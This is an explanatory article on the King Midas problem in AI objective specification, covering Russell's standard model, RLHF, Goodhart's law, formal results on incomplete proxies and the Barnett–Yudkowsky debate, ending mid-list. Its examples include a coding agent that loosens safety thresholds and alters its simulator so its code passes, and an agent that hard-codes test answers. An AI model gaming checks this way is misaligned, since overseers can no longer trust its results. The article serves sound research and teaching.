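# Specifying human preferences for AI optimisation: the King Midas problem and preferences that vary

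## What the King Midas problem is

The King Midas problem is the difficulty of telling an artificial intelligence (AI) system what to aim for. A system that optimises needs an objective, which is the quantity or goal its designers build or train it to maximise, and people cannot write down what they want completely or correctly. A capable system may then achieve the stated objective at the expense of things its designers cared about but left out. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes him on a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly and does terrible harm because the objective is wrong: "It's the old King Midas problem."

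Ovid tells the story in the *Metamorphoses*, which Theoi's *Midas*, an online collection of ancient sources, gives in English. The god Bacchus offers Midas, king of Phrygia, a reward of his choice for returning the god's foster-father, Silenus. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn at once to gold. He tries the gift on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth and an apple, and he is delighted. Then his servants lay a meal. The bread stiffens in his hand and the wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. Hungry and thirsty, he begs Bacchus to take the gift back, and the god sends him to bathe at the source of the river Pactolus, where the water washes the power away. (The daughter whom he turns to gold in many modern retellings does not appear in Ovid.)

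The Midas story matters for AI because Bacchus granted the wish exactly as Midas stated it, and the wish left out part of what he wanted. Midas wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat. He had no reason to mention this, because ordinary ways of getting gold don't turn bread to metal. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, read the tale as one about language as well as greed, since Midas could not list in advance every restriction his wish needed. If greed were the only problem, a modest wish would be safe, but a modest wish can also leave out restrictions it needs.

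### From Wiener's warning to the standard model

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), gives two examples of getting what one asked for with disastrous results. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father makes a modest wish to a talisman for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at work, and the employer sends the father £200 in consolation. In Wiener's second example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

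Wiener's warning applied to machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in. He wrote that people who start such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had some evidence that designers could lose track of what their machines were doing. Draughts programs of the time learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

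Wiener took the argument further in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* He observed that people usually get what they want by feedback: they compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong. They lose that protection when they can't inspect a machine's work until it has finished. He also argued that vague instructions, based on a partial view of human purpose, had been fairly harmless in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on them thoroughly. If he was right, the same careless instruction becomes more dangerous as the machine that carries it out improves. He did not expect failsafe devices to remove this danger, since an engineer can design one only against a danger that somebody has already recognised.

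Half a century later, Russell (2014) restated the point in terms of optimisation in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell offered this as a general observation, and theorists have since proved a version of it for incomplete objectives. In conference slides, Russell (2017) placed Wiener's sentence next to King Midas and pointed out that AI shares a weakness with economics, statistics, operations research and control theory, since all of them take the objective as given from outside.

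In this way of working, which Russell calls the standard model, people fix the objective and the machine pursues it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the model back to Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probability by advising people to maximise the expected value of the outcome, and Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, an inner measure of value. AI researchers adopted the resulting idea of rationality and considered a machine intelligent to the extent that they could expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A route planner that finds the shortest path to a goal fits the model, and so does a system that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

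The standard model has worked well, and Russell does not deny it. It produced the programs that beat the world champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2017. The rules of those games define the whole objective, so a designer can give it to the machine in full. Outside such settings, he argues, people are very unlikely to be able to specify their objectives completely and correctly. He therefore calls the standard model "a mistake", which he traces to a definition that researchers carried over from humans to machines. People benefit from being good at achieving their own objectives, but a machine that is good at achieving its objective benefits them only as far as that objective matches theirs. He proposes instead a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he treats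 the standard model as the special case in which somebody has stated the objective in full.

People can still disagree about how often the gap matters. In a 2019 reply to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could have general intelligence yet lack the common sense and social judgment that would temper an absurd goal. Her objection has some force against the idea of a brilliant machine that misreads a plain request, but less against Russell's argument, which concerns the quantity that designers have built the machine to maximise. A system could in principle represent quite accurately what Midas meant and still have an objective that rewards only gold, though whether present systems behave that way is an empirical question.

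### Six terms and a ride home

A cyclist can ride home from work by a canal path (30 minutes, quiet), by back streets (26 minutes) or by a main road (20 minutes, full of lorries). Her *preference* is her ranking of one option above another, whether she states it, shows it in her choices or holds it on reflection. She ranks the canal path first, then the back streets, then the main road. If her preferences meet certain conditions, a *utility function* can represent them by giving each outcome a numerical score. Hers might give the canal path 10, the back streets 7 and the main road 0.

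The designers of her route-planning app know none of these numbers, but they can measure minutes, so they make short travel time the app's *objective*. Travel time is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in that omits or distorts part of what she wants. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on an objective. In the app, the optimiser is the search through the street map, and it returns the main road. If the designers used a learning system instead of the map search, they would also need a *reward function*, the score that the system receives for its actions and is trained to maximise. They might subtract one point for every minute of the ride. The main road would then score −20 and the canal −30, so the system would be trained towards the road that the cyclist likes least.

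The app has not malfunctioned. Travel time is often a good proxy, since the cyclist would also take the shorter of two equally quiet canal paths. It fails once the search reaches routes that differ in something travel time does not measure. The utility function and the reward function are easy to confuse because both are scores. The utility function describes the cyclist's preferences, while the designers made the reward function, which is what an optimiser maximises.

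### When a utility function exists

The cyclist has a utility function only if her preferences are orderly enough. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions for preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four conditions, and Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* calls the last one substitution.

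- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, she prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. She never finds two options impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
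- Independence: if she ranks A at least as high as B, she keeps that ranking when each of them is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option C.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a function *u* over outcomes such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, summed over its possible outcomes $x_i$.

Continuity also gives us a way to find the numbers. Suppose a warden sometimes locks the canal gate, and a cyclist who finds it locked has to take the main road. We can score the canal 10 and the main road 0. If she is indifferent between taking the back streets and trying the canal when the gate has a 70% chance of being open, the back streets must score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. She would therefore try the canal if the chance were 90%, because trying it would score 9, but take the back streets if the chance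 were 50%, because trying the canal would score only 5.

The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying all her scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the choices the function implies. Because her scale has no natural zero or unit, her 7 and a neighbour's 7 need not represent equal satisfaction.

The theorem makes the ambition of the standard model of AI coherent, because a person who meets the conditions has a single utility function that would score every option correctly. But it does not help designers write that function down. The function must also cover far more than three routes home, since Russell takes the relevant preferences to range over lotteries among complete futures. And some people may not meet the conditions. A woman who cannot rank a job abroad against living near an ageing parent, and who is not indifferent between them either,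 violates completeness, so no single utility function represents her preferences. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reviews empirical and conceptual criticism of the theory, which economists use to predict choices as well as to recommend them.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Designers who cannot write a function down can try to estimate one, and the best-known way to do this for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score highly. The second step uses a formula that Bradley and Terry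 published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A over B is $1/(1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B)))$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the last step as maximising the expected score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

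This spares people from having to state in full what they want, because they only have to say which of two answers is better. But when developers train against the fitted scores, they are again working within the standard model, with a learned objective instead of a written one. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". He also describes RLHF as only one component of post-training, alongside a newer method that rewards a model for results in domains where they can be verified. With that method, developers again specify part of the objective directly.

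The fitted score may not measure what people want, for several reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters judge under instructions and time pressure and within a particular culture. A rater may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. The formula was first used to match players in games, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found it unclear why it should turn comparisons of text into rewards, before supplying a theoretical basis for the practice. The most serious problem for this report is that the score can hide disagreement among raters. If 73% of the recorded choices favour A, every rater may lean slightly towards A and waver, or 73% of them may always want A while the rest always want B. A's fitted lead is one point in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling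 many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss function they used to fit them.

### What the word "preferences" hides

Russell's claim that an AI system should serve human preferences leaves at least four questions open, all of which apply to the cyclist's app.

One question is which preferences count. She may type "fastest route", ride along the canal most evenings and, if asked to think it over, decide that she would rather take the bus and read. Her request, her behaviour and her considered view give three different rankings. Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, not "ground truth". That is plausible, but it does not settle which of their preferences the request is evidence of.

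The timing of her preferences also matters, because they can change. She may come to hate the canal after one winter, or love the bus after a month of riding it. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035 or some average over time, and leaves the question open.

It is also unclear whose preferences the system should satisfy. A popular app that sends thousands of cyclists down back streets affects the residents, who never installed it, and the children who will grow up there. These people may also come from a different culture, with different ideas about what a street is for.

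When more than one person's preferences count, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them into one ranking or score, a step called aggregation. For example, nine cyclists might mildly prefer the back streets, where the traffic keeps one resident awake. A majority vote would favour the cyclists, while a sum of utilities might favour the resident. But summing utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment of how much an outcome matters to one person relative to another, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale does not provide one.

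A company that trains a model by RLHF answers all four questions, even if it has not considered them. It uses the comparisons that people report, on the day they report them, from the raters it happened to recruit, and it combines them by whatever rule its fitting procedure implies.

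## How an incomplete objective does damage when it is optimised

Midas could have repaired his wish by asking for a touch that spared food and drink. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that a wish repaired in this way would always need another condition.

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the outcome somehow comes about without breaking the laws of physics. Its owner can also specify a quantity, and the device then makes futures in which that quantity is large more likely. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

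The owner in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He holds up her photograph so that the device can identify her body, and he sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre. The device also has a regret button, and it strongly disfavours any future in which the owner presses it. A burning beam kills him before he can reach the button, so he never presses it.

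Suppose he had ruled out futures in which the building's materials scatter. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each ban leaves another gap because he foresees one bad future and records his judgement of that future alone. He bases that judgement on his wish that she should live, which he has not entered and which would also lead him to reject many futures he has not thought of. He is unlikely to think of them, since a human rescuer would never consider methods such as blowing up the house.

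Entering the value itself works better than entering bans. Requiring that she be alive rules out both the explosion and the fall, but it still allows a future in which she survives with terrible burns. He therefore also has to specify her health, her state of mind, and whether the family dog or a stranger may die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

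The story gives firmer support to a weaker conclusion, that a short wish leaves gaps. The gap about the dog is much less harmful than the gap about the mother's life, and the story gives no reason to think that every gap is disastrous. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said that his point was how much information human values contain, and that he had never claimed a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them. Whether language models have made the argument out of date is a separate dispute.

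Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how much a designer would have to specify. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and the simulation tests its code passes. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They grant that the designer can patch any failure she has identified, including these two, but she could not list every such failure in advance.

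Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain when a highly capable system pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one of them turns out to be attainable. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in a hundred is safe, any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is only 290 kilobytes. They reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of them. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a person who learns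 that one explosion is bad learns something about other explosions. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

### What the omission costs

Designers will write specifications that are less than complete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when such a specification is optimised. In the model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Her utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are scarce, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ is a function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* also has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall.

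The human has to work through a robot, and she gives it a proxy that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* < *L*. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and maximises the proxy. There are no other assumptions about the robot, so the results do not depend on a particular algorithm or on hostility towards people.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute has fallen to its floor. Suppose the robot settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute, such as the quiet of a street, was still above its floor. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, making the street slightly less quiet would free some of the resource. The robot could use it to increase a mentioned attribute, such as the speed of traffic, without exceeding the limit. This would raise the proxy, which depends on speed but not on quiet.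 The original state therefore did not give the highest possible proxy, so the robot would not have settled there.

This need not be a disaster, because a floor may be quite comfortable. Theorem 2 identifies when optimisation must push utility below any level *u* that one cares to name. It has two conditions:

- For every level *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, which means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
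- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

These conditions are sufficient. For any utility level *u*, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor allows it, the robot can exceed that score by starting from that state, lowering an unmentioned attribute a little further and raising a mentioned one. A robot that optimises the proxy completely must therefore eventually pass the highest score in the set, and from then on utility is below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse. If the compactness condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

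A hypothetical factory shows how the loss can grow without limit. Its owner divides 10 units of effort between output, *a*, and maintenance, *m*, and can let maintenance fall below zero by running up a backlog. Her utility is $-2^{-a} - 2^{-m}$, so each further unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. With five units of each, her utility is about −0.06. A robot that maximises output alone lowers her utility to −32 when output reaches 15 and the backlog 5, and to −1,024 when output reaches 20 and the backlog 10.

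The problem usually comes from diminishing returns, as in the factory owner's case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility a human gains from spending a little more of the resource on it. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, then under some technical conditions the first requirement of Theorem 2 holds. Early trades may benefit the factory owner, but later ones give up something scarce for more of what she already has in plenty.

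### Four attributes and a budget of 100

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a system that ranks posts or videos. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes may sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

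The paper describes a starting point with high diversity and well-being but gives no values for it and no floor. For illustration, this reference uses its own starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7) and a floor of zero below. The robot raises revenue and engagement together and lowers diversity and well-being together, using the whole budget throughout.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
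|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from the first row of the table to the last. True utility climbs from 16 to 20, the most the budget allows, and then falls below where it began. It turns down because each extra point of revenue takes away more diversity than the one before. Diversity falls by about a seventh of a point per extra point of revenue at the start, by one point at (5, 5, 5, 5), and by about seven at (7, 7, 1, 1). The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes all the remaining diversity and well-being.

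In the paper's plot, true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever of the six possible pairs the designer chooses.

### Goodhart's law

The ranking system's curve is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

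While the proxy rises from 2 to 10, revenue and engagement are a good measure of what the designer wants. An analyst with data from only this range would find that the proxy and true utility always rose together, and might recommend maximising the proxy. Doing so would take the system past 10, where true utility falls as the proxy rises.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the reversal to competition for a resource. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to explain how it can also arise from selection alone. In this account, the proxy equals the true goal plus an error. A very high proxy score might come from real merit or from a large error, and the outcome depends on which is more common among extreme scores. For example, an employer might hire the top scorer on a test. If nobody can gain much by luck or cheating, the best of a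 million applicants will be very able. If a few cheats can score higher than any honest applicant, a bigger pool makes the employer more likely to hire a cheat.

Statisticians describe this by comparing the tails of two distributions, that of the goal and that of the error in the proxy. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful, which is called benign Goodhart. As the error's tail grows heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, so further optimisation achieves nothing. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and more optimisation does harm. Mathematicians have proved these results only for specific families of distributions.

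Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. They also argue that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because that would require a formal statement of the true goal. The second argument is stronger. If nobody knows the shape of the error's tail, nobody can be confident that it is heavy, so the first argument depends on a judgement about how many dimensions designers leave out.

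Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape in an experiment published in 2023 and summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026). As they optimised a language model harder against a learned reward, that reward kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. However, their "true" score came from a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human judges, so the experiment shows one learned measure diverging from another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly says that in current training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality early on, but the score later comes to depend on superficial features that used to accompany quality.

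### When the damage does not follow

The outcome in the ranking example is much better if diversity and well-being can't fall far. With a floor of 4 for each, the robot stops when revenue and engagement reach about 5.8, and true utility is 19.7, close to the best possible. With a floor of 1, true utility ends at 16, where it began, and only floors below 1 produce a loss. A law or a professional standard might supply such a floor, but only for an attribute that somebody had already thought to protect.

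The starting point also matters. If the platform had begun at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its budget unused, fully optimising the same proxy would have raised true utility from 4 to 14.1. This is a large improvement, though far below the 20 available, and many real uses of crude targets may have similar results. Losses in this example also cannot be unlimited, as they were in the factory, because squaring makes a negative attribute use up as much of the budget as a positive one, so the robot gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero.

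Stopping early would help most, since the designer could have stopped at 20. But nothing unusual happens to the proxy as it passes 10, so she has to watch true utility itself, which she left out of the proxy partly because it was hard to measure. Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy and some degree of optimisation that beats acting without any information, however few bits the proxy contains. They compare this with two common practices in AI development: ending training early, and penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, as developers do in RLHF. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable degree of optimisation.

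Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot can give up one attribute without giving up the others. Suppose instead that diversity always equalled revenue and well-being always equalled engagement, because users paid attention only to varied content that did them good. Maximising revenue and engagement would then lead to (5, 5, 5, 5), and the short proxy would be as good as the full one. Everyday proxies often work for this reason. For example, a shop that pursues profit usually has to serve its customers tolerably well.

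Such links may hold only within the range that people have observed. Before Midas made his wish, getting more gold had never stopped him from eating. A more powerful optimiser searches a wider range of actions, including ways of earning revenue that no previous platform had tried, and it will use any that break the link if they score higher. An observed correlation is therefore most reassuring when a system does roughly what people have done before.

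### How fragile value is

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is much stronger than what the theorems show. In his view, a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality, because losing any one of several dimensions of human value would ruin everything. If the goals omitted boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience for ever. If they omitted contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that simulate happiness.

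The closest thing to a formal argument for the claim that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) is known as extremal Goodhart. Two similar utility functions may agree closely across a limited range of options but not at all across the far larger range that extreme optimisation searches. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong function would then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random. Anyone who expects a random arrangement of matter to have little value should therefore expect the same of the optimised future.

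Carlsmith does not find this argument conclusive. He thinks its defenders would need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Deleting boredom altogether is a drastic change, so it is poor evidence of the effect of valuing boredom slightly too little.

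The ranking example shows this. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement a weight of 1.2 and the other two a weight of 0.8. Complete optimisation then yields a true utility of 19.6 out of 20. A 20% error in every weight reduces true utility by 2%, whereas leaving out two attributes reduces it by 29%.

But a small error can also do a lot of damage in other circumstances. Suppose the budget is a fixed total of 20 points and the designer values each of the four attributes at its square root, so that five points in each are worth 8.9 in total. A proxy that counts every point equally, with a 1% bonus for revenue, puts all 20 points into revenue, where they are worth only 4.5. This proxy includes everything she cares about but misses her diminishing returns. How much damage a slightly wrong proxy does therefore depends on the kind of error and the trade-offs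 available.

Carlsmith also doubts the argument because it proves too much. It sets no limit on which differences in values matter, so it should apply between people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss or with life in a simulation. If small differences ruin everything under extreme optimisation, a future optimised for those friends' values would be worthless to Yudkowsky. So would a future optimised for almost anyone else's values, and perhaps a person would find even a future optimised for their own values worthless if those values had first shifted a little. Carlsmith regards the reply that people would agree if they thought for long enough as a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. He expects that many people with the power to optimise the future would do far better than a machine devoted to making paperclips, the standard example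 of an AI system with a worthless goal. If he is right, the argument fails for at least some differences in values, and it may fail for some AI systems too.

He also asks, in passing, whether designers could give an AI system values that *saturate*, meaning that beyond some point more of a good adds almost nothing. The theorems would not apply to such a system, because they assume a proxy that always rises. If the ranking proxy stopped rising once revenue and engagement each reached 5, the robot would gain nothing by cutting diversity further. But nothing in the proxy would protect diversity, and the designer would have to know that 5 was the right place to stop.

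### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and prove that each works in their model. Both proofs need further assumptions, including that the human's returns do not increase as she gets more of any good.

Under the first, the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is correct about the attributes it mentions, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, and the decline in the table cannot happen. However, the robot may be unable to do anything. From (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so the robot cannot improve on the starting score of 16. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where almost half the budget is unused, it can reach the maximum score of 20. A limit on impact therefore works best when there are unused resources, and it blocks beneficial trades as well as harmful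 ones.

It also requires the robot to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed, and listing them was the original difficulty. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by restricting change in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising an AI system for how much its existence changes the probabilities of different states of the world. Others have tried to learn from demonstrations which effects to avoid. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared several ways of restricting change in small simulated worlds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

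Under the second remedy, the human checks the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Checking is not enough on its own, because in the worst case the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before she could react. Her only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore also assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires.

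With such a robot, the human should include in the proxy the *J* attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Sufficiently small steps will then provably increase her true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), these attributes are revenue and engagement, so the designer's original proxy was a good choice at the time, but it became a bad one because she kept it after the sensitivities changed. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and she should stop the robot. If she arrives late and finds the system at (7, 7, 1, 1), she should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

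The proof assumes that the robot changes the world slowly relative to the time between her checks, and that it doesn't interfere with her ability to change the proxy. The Outcome Pump violated both assumptions when the beam fell on its owner. The proof also assumes that she can see the whole state of the world, including the well-being she couldn't measure well enough to put in the proxy.

Updating the proxy can also stall before it reaches the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so a designer who can include only two in the proxy has no guarantee of improvement, and true utility stays at 19.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies avoids this. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. Enough of these steps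 lead to the best possible state, which is worth 20 in the example. The combination requires the assumptions of both remedies, and the designer must know at every step which attribute has the highest sensitivity and which has the lowest, even among those she cannot measure.

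## Whether systems that understand language still follow goals literally

The designer of the ranking system left well-being out of her proxy because she could not measure it. She could instead describe two versions of the feed to a language model and ask which would be better for the community, and the answer would probably be sensible. The owner of the Outcome Pump could likewise have asked a language model whether his mother should leave the building alive. If a machine can supply the conditions that people forget to state, the King Midas problem may be less serious than it seemed.

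The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this case in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had warned for years about badly specified goals.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett separated two tasks that designers face. The first is to specify value by producing a function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second is to build a machine that pursues whatever the function rates highly. He claimed progress only on the first. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values or accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced AI would fail to understand them.

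He did argue that MIRI had treated specification as hard in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. By 2023, GPT-4 would say that the flood was a bad outcome if someone described it. GPT-4 also usually did what its users meant, even when they had typed something slightly different.

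Barnett's argument depends on people being able to use these answers. A machine that understood human values but lied about them, or stayed silent, would not help anyone write an objective. A model that answers when asked gives the designer something close to an explicit function, since an optimiser could in principle score each outcome by querying the model. Barnett thought an average person's judgement was a fair standard for such a function, because Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had described the missing information as the judgements the wisher himself would make. On this view, human values are too complex to write out by hand, so machines must learn them, but this complexity is little evidence about whether a safe machine is hard to build.

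### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

In his 2024 note on the essay, Yudkowsky separated a system's beliefs from its preferences. A model's ability to predict what people would say about the mother in the fire shows only that the information is in its beliefs, while the essay was about what has to be in its preferences. He used 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure for the information needed, and said that anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose much the same problem. The 2.3 million bits in Marklund and colleagues' simplest case fall within that range. He allowed that entering the bits might be as easy as having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions, but someone still has to enter them into the system's preferences.

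Barnett answered that language models already do more than predict. They generally carry out instructions as the user intended, which shows how they behave as well as what they know. He also asked what evidence would count against Yudkowsky's theory, and suggested two observations. One was a model that matched a person at the 99th percentile on long computer tasks, but still followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down or modify it. The other was a world in which AI had sped up science so much that shops sold strawberries identical down to their cells, without a catastrophe along the way.

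Soares made a different objection, that everyday moral judgement may be the wrong target. A model can work out that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thought the hard part was finding a concept that remains good when a powerful optimiser pursues it, and that people's answers to moral dilemmas do not contain one. He did not think people could state such a concept directly either. Careful people might identify it indirectly, for example by describing a process of reflection whose conclusions the machine should follow, but small errors in how a model represents human reflection could then produce large differences in the result.

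When Barnett asked for something models would be unable to do, Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent indirect proposals of this kind. He admitted that this only loosely tested the ability he had in mind. He also estimated that choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting a machine to aim at any chosen goal.

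In an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a learned reward kept rising after the true score had begun to fall, which gives Soares's objection some support. A language model acting as a judge is also a learned measure. It may be accurate about familiar outcomes but wrong about the strange ones a strong optimiser would find, so Barnett's function looks more useful for checking ordinary plans than for choosing whichever conceivable future it rates highest.

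Participants in the debate also disagreed about whether a short pointer to human values is worth much. One side argued that designers no longer need to enter thousands of bits, because a line of code can tell a system to ask a language model what is good. A sceptic replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is an equally short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while designers could build a model into the system and give it the full context. But the system must still act on the model's answers, which Yudkowsky and Soares considered the hard part.

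The two sides agree that current models can describe what people want. They disagree about whether good behaviour now is evidence of what a system pursues, and whether that behaviour would continue under much stronger optimisation. Nobody can yet test such optimisation at the scale Yudkowsky has in mind, but researchers can measure whether current models do what a user meant when a score or a gap in the instructions gives them a reason to do something else.

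### Three ways to miss what a user meant

Suppose a programmer asks an agent, a language model that can take actions on a computer, to make a failing program pass its tests.

- The agent might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, while the program stays broken. This is *specification gaming*: scoring well on the stated objective by means that its author did not intend.
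- It might correct the one line that the programmer mentioned and leave the same fault in the next line, or stop to ask permission for a change that the request plainly covered. It has then read the instruction too narrowly.
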